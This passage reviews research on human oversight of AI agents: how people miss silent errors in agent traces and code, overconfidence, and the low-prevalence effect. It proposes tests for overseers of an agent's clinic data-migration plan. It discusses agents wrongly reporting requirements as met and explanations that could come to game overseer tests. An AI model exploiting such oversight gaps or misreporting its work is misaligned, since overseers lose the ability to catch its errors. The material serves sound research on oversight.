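In the second study, people judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement that was met according to the trace. People could also open the full trace.

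| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The table is weak evidence that one summary is better than another. The gap between 39 and 65 percent is six judgments out of 23, and each summary came with its own tasks, so the Flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

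Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." But an agent following a sensible plan can find the right page and still copy the wrong number from it.

Thinking about the process did help people find some errors. One person rejected an answer because the task depended on whether a reviewer had a child, and the agent never read the review to find out. So people can find a missing step by reviewing the process, but they are less likely to notice a step that the agent did badly.

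Understanding a plan may therefore not protect against errors, because people who understand a plan can also see why its steps are reasonable. In the run where the agent compared a database with itself, an overseer who knows what the comparison is for sees the step they expected, with the result they expected, and is reassured even though the step was carried out wrongly. To catch the error, they have to use the step's purpose to work out what a correct comparison would show, which is the names of two different databases, and check for those names.

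Experienced programmers also rely on plans in this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' company. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and reviewed the plan instead of the code. Developers often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they rarely watched the agent while it worked. They mostly gave it small tasks, so checking this lightly may have been a sensible use of their time, but it would be risky for a transfer of patient records.

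Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of AI agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Ten of them often watched their agents for mistakes, but most found the traces illegible and caught errors only occasionally. One user, for example, stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

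The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
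| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With only 12 people, the ranges are very wide. The true difference in speed could be zero, and the range for confidence only just excludes zero.

The figures also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected none of the right answers, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary trace.

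People's confidence did not show whether they had caught an error. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident when they missed a wrong answer (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). The researchers suspect that the green check marks may have contributed. They based these marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. The entry "Comparison passed" in the clinic's log has the same weakness.

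People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many still found the amount of text overwhelming, so information overload may have contributed here too, as the apartment researchers suspected it had in their own experiments.

### Silent and visible failures

All of these errors were silent, meaning that no warning appeared. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared silent failures with visible ones. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several had realised only when something went wrong that they weren't checking properly. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

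The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The visible failures have no comparable figure, because nobody could move on to the next task until the code passed the checks. A step-failure question resembles a visible failure because it tells people about the failure, while the programmers had to find the silent defects themselves.

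In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmers rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found similar overconfidence among 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should hold at that point in a program, much like the condition a step in a plan secures. The 86 programmers were right about 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment.

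A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some of the tasks were much harder than others, so the researchers call this result suggestive.

### Where the checking stopped

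In one task, the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the 71 silent defects.

| Stage | Number of defects |
|---|---|
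| Did any check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk. Of the 43 misses, 29 happened because the person never checked anything specific to the task. In six of these, the person relied only on the automatic checks, and in the other 23 they did something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five other cases, the person had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

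This is some of the best evidence, though indirect, that understanding a purpose could help people detect errors. To think of the refund test, a person has to know what a refund should do to the total. But the requirements were available throughout, and many of those who missed the defect could probably have explained refunds correctly but didn't turn that knowledge into a test. Similarly, an overseer at the clinic might know that future appointments matter most but never look up one of next week's in the new system.

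The programmers fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second half, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people also did better when they compared different kinds of evidence. The researchers had 20 regular users of AI agents review finished runs, some with only the chat and the output and others also with a diagram of what the agent had done. People who looked only at the output judged one run in ten correctly, and neither of the two who looked only at the diagram was right. When people compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, they were right in 17 of 23 sessions. More careful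 people may be more likely to make such comparisons, so the comparisons may not fully explain the better results.

One of these runs closely resembled the clinic's self-comparison. The agent was supposed to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet and skip those already there. It read the existing reviews but then ignored them and added everything. Only two of 11 people judged the run correctly, and both had the diagram. Checking only whether the agent had read the existing reviews would not have revealed the error.

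### Experience and eye movements

Programming skill seems to have helped people find silent defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was significant (a correlation of 0.34, p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true in the clinic, a receptionist who knows the appointments might be a better overseer than someone who uses agents every day.

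People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects.

The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. Overall, their eyes came to rest 147 times a minute when they fixed a defect and 167 times a minute when they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern, with their eyes coming to rest more often during the task they got right. These measures therefore can't identify a good reviewer. They describe how people's eyes moved rather than what they looked at, so they don't conflict with de Winter and colleagues' finding that students who looked at the right dial detected more crossings.

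### What scored questions could add

Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested beforehand whether people understood the purpose of the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people for their reasons, but only after each verdict, when they might have been justifying a decision they had already made. So we can't tell whether people who trusted a reasonable-looking process understood the task better or worse than those who caught the error.

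Wu and colleagues came closer, because the same people judged the runs and answered scored questions about them. With the diagram, people answered 82 percent of the questions correctly and judged 15 of 23 runs correctly. Without it, they answered 57 percent correctly and judged seven of 23 correctly. But the researchers don't report whether the people who answered best also judged best. The questions were about how the agent had done the task, not why, and people answered them after giving their verdicts. Every run also contained an error, so someone who rejected every run would have judged them all correctly. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people also answered scored questions about agents' traces, but the purpose was to compare two displays.

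Adding questions about purpose to an experiment like Dissanayake and colleagues' could show whether and how understanding a plan's purpose helps people find errors. People who answer well might be more likely to choose a relevant check, or they might run the same general checks as everyone else but interpret the results better. If they did neither, the questions would be of little use for choosing overseers. The tasks with correct code would also let researchers count false alarms, such as needless changes to working code.

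The questions would need to be worded so that they don't give away the defect. Asking what the total should be after a charge and an equal refund, for example, would almost give people the test that exposes it. The scores would also have to be a better predictor of who finds the defect than people's own ratings of their Python skill, which take a few seconds to collect.

Such an experiment would also need many more people. Bakdash and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. If the true correlation between answers and detection were the same, a study of 36 people would have about a one-in-three chance of a significant result, and a study of 12 people would have about a one-in-eight chance.

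## Building a set of questions for one plan and checking that it predicts detection

An experiment like this needs scored questions with agreed answers. For the clinic plan, a tester can write most of them by taking each condition the plan relies on and supposing it fails.

### From causal links to questions

Planning researchers have long used causal links to determine what a program should monitor. *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure* (Reece and Tate, 1994) describes a system that builds one monitor for each link. The monitor switches on once a step has secured a condition and stays on until the step that needs that condition has run. If a step on Monday secures a condition that a step on Thursday needs, the program can detect a problem on Tuesday instead of on Thursday.

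The tester can make the same kind of list for the clinic.

| Condition | What secures it | When it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The old records don't change | Freeze | From the start of the transfer until the switch |
| A working copy exists elsewhere | Backup | From the start of the transfer until nobody could need a restore |
| The new system holds every appointment | Transfer | From the switch onwards |
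| Somebody knows the copy is complete | Comparison | At the switch |
| Staff book in the new system | Switch | From the switch onwards |
| Staff can recover a missing appointment | 30-day wait | Until day 30 |

The tester has to add the backup by hand, because it has no link.

A condition can fail because the step meant to secure it never did, or because something later undid it. Either kind of failure can become a question. Here are eight such questions, with answers and reasons.

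1. *The freeze lapses for ten minutes during the transfer, which then finishes without errors. What should happen before the switch?* The agent should find the records that changed in those ten minutes and copy them again, or repeat the transfer. It may have copied an appointment just before a receptionist moved it.
2. *The backup finishes, but the file won't open. What should happen?* The agent should make a backup that opens before it starts the transfer, and lift the freeze if that will take hours. Without a working copy, the clinic couldn't recover from a transfer that damaged the records.
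3. *Just before the switch, the manager remembers that the physiotherapist keeps appointments in a separate calendar. What should happen?* Someone should copy those appointments too, or the physiotherapist should keep using the calendar until someone can. The purpose covers all the clinic's appointments, not just those in the old system.
4. *The new system won't let the agent read the records back, so the comparison can't run. The transfer reported no errors. What should happen?* The switch should wait until somebody has checked the copy another way. A transfer can report no errors and still leave records behind.
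5. *On the morning of the switch, one receptionist's computer can't open the new system. The receptionist takes bookings on paper and a colleague types them in straight away. Should the clinic go back to the old system?* No, it should carry on and repair the computer. The clinic is open and every booking reaches the new system.
6. *On day 20, a patient arrives for an appointment that isn't in the new system. What should happen?* Staff should look in the old copy, search for other missing appointments, and postpone the deletion until they know the cause. The clinic kept the old copy for exactly this.
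7. *Nobody but the agent can open the old system from Saturday evening until Monday morning. The agent will do everything up to and including the switch on Sunday. Which step could it leave out?* It could leave out the freeze, because nobody could change the records anyway.
8. *On day 30 the deletion fails, and the supplier can't fix it for a month. No appointments are missing. What should happen?* The clinic can wait for the supplier. The dental practice with the same six steps would have to wipe its server some other way.

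The lapse in the freeze is a good test because the comparison probably wouldn't reveal the damage. Moving an appointment doesn't change the number of records, and a sample of 200 out of 40,000 has only a 0.5 percent chance of including any particular record.

### Watching the reasons behind a plan

Changes in conditions can also make a plan easier or make a different plan better. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planning program that records the reasons for its choices and monitors only the facts those reasons depend on, including facts that led it to reject an alternative. If it planned to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh because Washington had bad weather, it keeps monitoring the weather in both cities.

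A change can make the program add steps to the plan, cut steps from it, or switch to a plan it had rejected. In one of their examples, a military planner has to make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that troops could use. If somebody discovers another bridge, the program adds a step to destroy it. If a bridge becomes unusable for some other reason, the program cuts the steps for destroying it. The physiotherapist's calendar is like the newly discovered bridge, and the weekend when nobody can open the old system is like the bridge that no longer needs destroying.

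Veloso and colleagues warn that before cutting steps, the program must check that they don't also do something else. For example, if the agent copied the records on Sunday but didn't switch the staff over until noon on Monday, receptionists could spend Monday morning entering bookings that would never reach the new system. The freeze would then be essential on Monday, even though it was unnecessary on Sunday. A tester could ask both versions of the question to find out whether an overseer knows how long the condition has to last.

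Questions about rejected plans are harder to write, because an overseer usually sees only the plan the agent chose. The tester would need the agent's list of alternatives. Suppose the agent considered running both systems side by side, but rejected this because staff would have to enter every booking twice. If the supplier then offered a tool that copied bookings automatically, the overseer should say the idea deserves another look.

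In one of Veloso and colleagues' tests, a fact that the current plan relied on became false during planning. The program switched to a workable alternative when it was monitoring for such changes, but produced a faulty plan when it wasn't. The test used a small artificial problem and a change the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how much monitoring would help with real plans. The researchers also hadn't yet worked out how the program should decide whether a change was worth acting on. Making that decision is most of an overseer's job, and should-questions test it directly.

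### Scoring the answers

If the tester marked only the action, someone who answered "stop and tell someone" every time would be roughly right on five or six of the eight questions. The questions about the receptionist's computer and the unnecessary freeze are there partly to catch anyone who does this.

Multiple-choice questions add the problem of blind guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the usual correction:

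score = right answers − wrong answers / (choices per question − 1)

Someone who guesses on eight questions with four choices each can expect two right answers and six wrong ones, for a score of 2 − 6/3 = 0. Someone with five right answers scores 5 if they left the other three blank and 4 if they got them wrong.

The correction doesn't change the ranking if everyone answers every question. Lucky guessers keep their advantage, and timid people lose marks by leaving blanks where they could have ruled out some of the choices and guessed. Frary reports that studies have generally found little benefit or harm from it. For a handful of overseers, open questions are better, although someone has to mark them.

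The tester should mark the reasons too, since some of the army officers gave right answers for wrong reasons. Physics students do the same, and *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) describes tests that ask for both an answer and a reason, and sometimes for the student's confidence in each. Asking only for an answer and confidence isn't enough, because a student can be sure of a right answer that rests on a mistake.

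There are two common ways to combine the marks for an answer and its reason. In *Physical Review Physics Education Research*, Xiao, Han and colleagues explain that giving credit only when both are right excludes most lucky guesses, but misses students who partly understand. Marking them separately gives these students some credit, but also rewards guessing. A tester can do both, counting only fully correct pairs toward the pass mark and using the separate marks to decide what to explain again.

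### People who never saw the plan

Neither method removes the effect of general knowledge. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* found that college students scored well above chance on reading questions without seeing the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able secondary-school students how they answered without the passages. Most often, the students chose answers consistent with the other questions or used the whole set to work out what the passage was about.

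The clinic questions give away information in the same way. Anyone who reads the question about the failed deletion learns that the clinic keeps an old copy for 30 days, which helps them answer the one about the patient who arrives on day 20. The tester can reduce this problem by showing the questions one at a time, in a suitable order, and not letting people go back.

A control group can show how well people score from general knowledge and clues in the questions alone. The tester could give the questions to three groups with similar backgrounds: one that has seen nothing, one that has seen the plan's six steps, and one that has also learned its purpose. Suppose they average 4, 5 and 6.5 out of 8. General knowledge and clues would then account for 4 points, seeing the steps for 1, and knowing the purpose for only 1.5. The tester could replace any question that all three groups answered equally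 well.

### Who decides the right answers

The AI that wrote the plan could also write an answer key in seconds, but the key would reflect its own understanding of the purpose. Suppose the agent thinks its job is to move every record in the old database. When asked about the physiotherapist's calendar, it would answer that the switch should go ahead, because the calendar isn't in that database. An overseer who understood the clinic would object and lose a mark. The test would then measure agreement with the agent's declared purpose, and overseers who shared the agent's mistake would score better even though they are the least likely to correct it.

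It is better for people who had no part in the plan to write the key. The clinic's manager could decide what matters, and someone who has moved medical records before could work out which failures threaten it. If they answer separately, before reading the agent's explanation, the tester can drop or rewrite any questions they disagree on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing overseers who don't benefit when the AI's output gets approval, and the same rule makes sense for whoever writes the key. Using a different AI model would be cheaper, but two models can share a misunderstanding, especially if both have read the same plan.

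Independent authors can help only if they understand the plan well enough to know the effects of its failures. For example, an agent might propose to rebuild a hospital's network in thousands of steps, using a method that none of the hospital's engineers could have devised. The engineers would know that patient records must stay available, but they couldn't tell whether step 840 matters for that.

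The engineers could find some answers by experiment, making step 840 fail on a copy of the network and watching whether the records stay available. This can work because people can often recognise a bad outcome without understanding how a plan avoids it. But the engineers would learn only about the failures they thought to try and the harm that appeared during the test. If skipping a step caused records to vanish six months later, they would wrongly record in the answer key that the step could be skipped. If the engineers can't answer the questions even after studying the plan, the overseers probably can't either, which would mean that whoever approved the plan was trusting the agent rather than checking it.

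### Explanations that rehearse the questions

Even with a perfect answer key, a question doesn't test understanding if the overseer has just read the answer in the agent's explanation. If the explanation includes "If the backup fails, I will not start the transfer", for example, the overseer can answer the question about the backup from memory. The explanations that scored best in Poché and colleagues' experiments with hidden class names similarly gave the names away. A company that chooses or trains its agents according to how well overseers score will tend to end up with explanations that cover the likely questions, even if nobody intends it.

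The authors can write new questions after the agent has finished its explanation, and can change the details so that a memorised rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose the agent explains that it will hold the switch if any records are missing. A new question might be, *The comparison finds 12 records missing, and all 12 are duplicates that the manager asked the agent to leave out. What should happen?* The switch can go ahead, but someone who remembers only the rule will say to hold it.

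Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline that contains only leaked answers. The equivalent here is to give one group a list of failures and responses, without the plan or its purpose. If that group does as well as people who have studied the plan, the questions mostly measure recall.

But the tester will eventually run out of new questions, because a six-step plan has a limited number of failures worth asking about, and a capable agent can guess most of them. The tester also can't reasonably stop the agent from explaining what the backup is for, since overseers need to know that. Good explanations will therefore always overlap somewhat with rehearsed answers.

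### A study of the same people answering and watching

To test whether the scores predict detection, researchers could have people answer the questions, then watch runs of the plan on dummy data and stop any that go wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in agents' work to check whether people's judgment has slipped. Researchers would similarly plant deviations in these runs, along with harmless changes.

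The deviations should differ from the failures in the questions, or people will learn from the test what to look for. The self-comparison would be suitable, as would a step in the wrong order, a type of error that Ghosh and colleagues listed but didn't use in any of their tasks. For example, the agent might pass the comparison and then repeat part of the transfer, so the pass no longer applies to the records in the new system.

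The researchers would also need to measure general ability and attention, because either could raise both scores. A short reasoning test could measure ability. For attention, *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a task in which digits appear one at a time and people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Errors on this task correlate with lapses of attention in everyday life, although some researchers think the task is too easy to be a good measure of sustained attention.

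Some randomly chosen participants should watch the runs without answering questions first, to show whether the questions themselves change how many deviations people catch. It would also help to record which log lines people open and why they stop a run. Dissanayake and colleagues concluded that neither activity, confidence nor a correct final result is enough to show that someone is really overseeing an agent.

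### Calculating detection sensitivity

The standard measure of detection sensitivity is called d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who flags deviations and harmless changes equally often has a d' of 0, however many runs they stop.

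| Deviations flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Calculation | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.84 − (−1.28) | 2.12 |
| 90% | 70% | 1.28 − 0.52 | 0.76 |

The formula doesn't work for rates of 0 or 100 percent, where z is infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, used a common fix that counts a perfect record as half an error. With this fix, an overseer who caught all ten deviations would get a hit rate of 95 percent.

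*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that the measure is also unreliable when people raise very few false alarms. The study therefore needs many harmless changes that look suspicious. An experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe shows the problem. People watched a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. Most of the other words named ordinary objects, but for one group some named animals without four legs. People's sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers used all the responses, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals. Hardly anyone had mistaken an object for a four-legged animal, so as people became more reluctant to respond, their hits could fall but their false alarms had almost no room to.

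### How many people the study needs

The number of participants depends on how strong a correlation the researchers expect between the question scores and d'. A standard approximation is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the correlation is real. The function artanh transforms correlations so that their errors follow a normal curve. For the average correlation of 0.26 from research on situation awareness, artanh(r) is 0.266 and n is about 114.

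With 114 people and an observed correlation of 0.26, the plausible range for the true correlation would still run from 0.08 to 0.42. If a company passed the top half of candidates, between 53 and 64 percent of them would perform above the median. The study could show that the test had some value, but not whether it had enough to justify the effort of giving it.

The 114 people include only those who answer questions. The researchers would need about 45 more who watch without answering to have the same power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups.

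Separating understanding from general ability would take far more people. If ability correlates at 0.4 with both the question scores and detection, the correlation that remains after allowing for ability is (0.26 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²), or about 0.12. Detecting a correlation that small would take roughly 550 people. A company that only wants to choose good overseers might not care why the test works, unless a general aptitude test would work as well.

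### Rare deviations and long watches

If half the runs contain a deviation, participants will expect deviations. In real work, an overseer may see dozens of good runs for each bad one, and people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets, such as weapons in baggage or signs of disease in scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. In some experiments, the share of targets missed rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat overestimated.

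In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, people found 58 percent of the targets when half the displays contained one, but only 40 percent when a tenth did. False alarms fell from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. These averages give a d' of about 2.3 when targets were common and 2.4 when they were rare, so people were about as good at distinguishing displays with a target from those without, but less willing to say they had seen one.

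The same thing could happen to the overseer who catches 80 percent of deviations with 10 percent false alarms. If a series of good runs makes them more reluctant to stop the agent, they might catch only 50 percent of deviations, with false alarms on about 2 percent of harmless changes. Their d' would still be 2.12. They would understand the plan as well as before and could get the same score on the questions, but they would miss half the deviations instead of a fifth. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also affected, so expertise doesn't prevent this.

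Detection also declines during long watches. Klein and Feltmate trace the research on this to Norman Mackworth, who showed in 1948 that people detect fewer brief signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a break or feedback on their performance could reduce the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether people become more reluctant to respond, become less able to tell signals apart, or stop attending for a while. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 on a standardised scale, but some of that loss may come from a shortage of false alarms, as in the experiment with animal names.

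Overseers may have an advantage over Mackworth's participants, because a line in a log stays visible. In 1971, Donald Broadbent concluded from the research available then that detection doesn't decline when signals stay visible. But overseers benefit from this only if they go back and read the line.

Feedback could help or harm overseers. It reduced the decline in detection during Mackworth's long watches, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right was associated with a larger shift toward missing rare targets. Because targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An overseer who is repeatedly told that the last run was fine may likewise become slower to stop the next one.

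The validation study should therefore include a second session in which deviations are rare. If each of the 114 people watched 50 runs, only one of which contained a deviation, the researchers could measure how far detection fell on average. They would learn little about individuals, though, because each person would have only one deviation to catch.

Companies could make deviations seem less rare by regularly planting some in overseers' work. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known answers didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. For a plan like the clinic's, a second overseer might be just as effective, without anyone having to invent failures.
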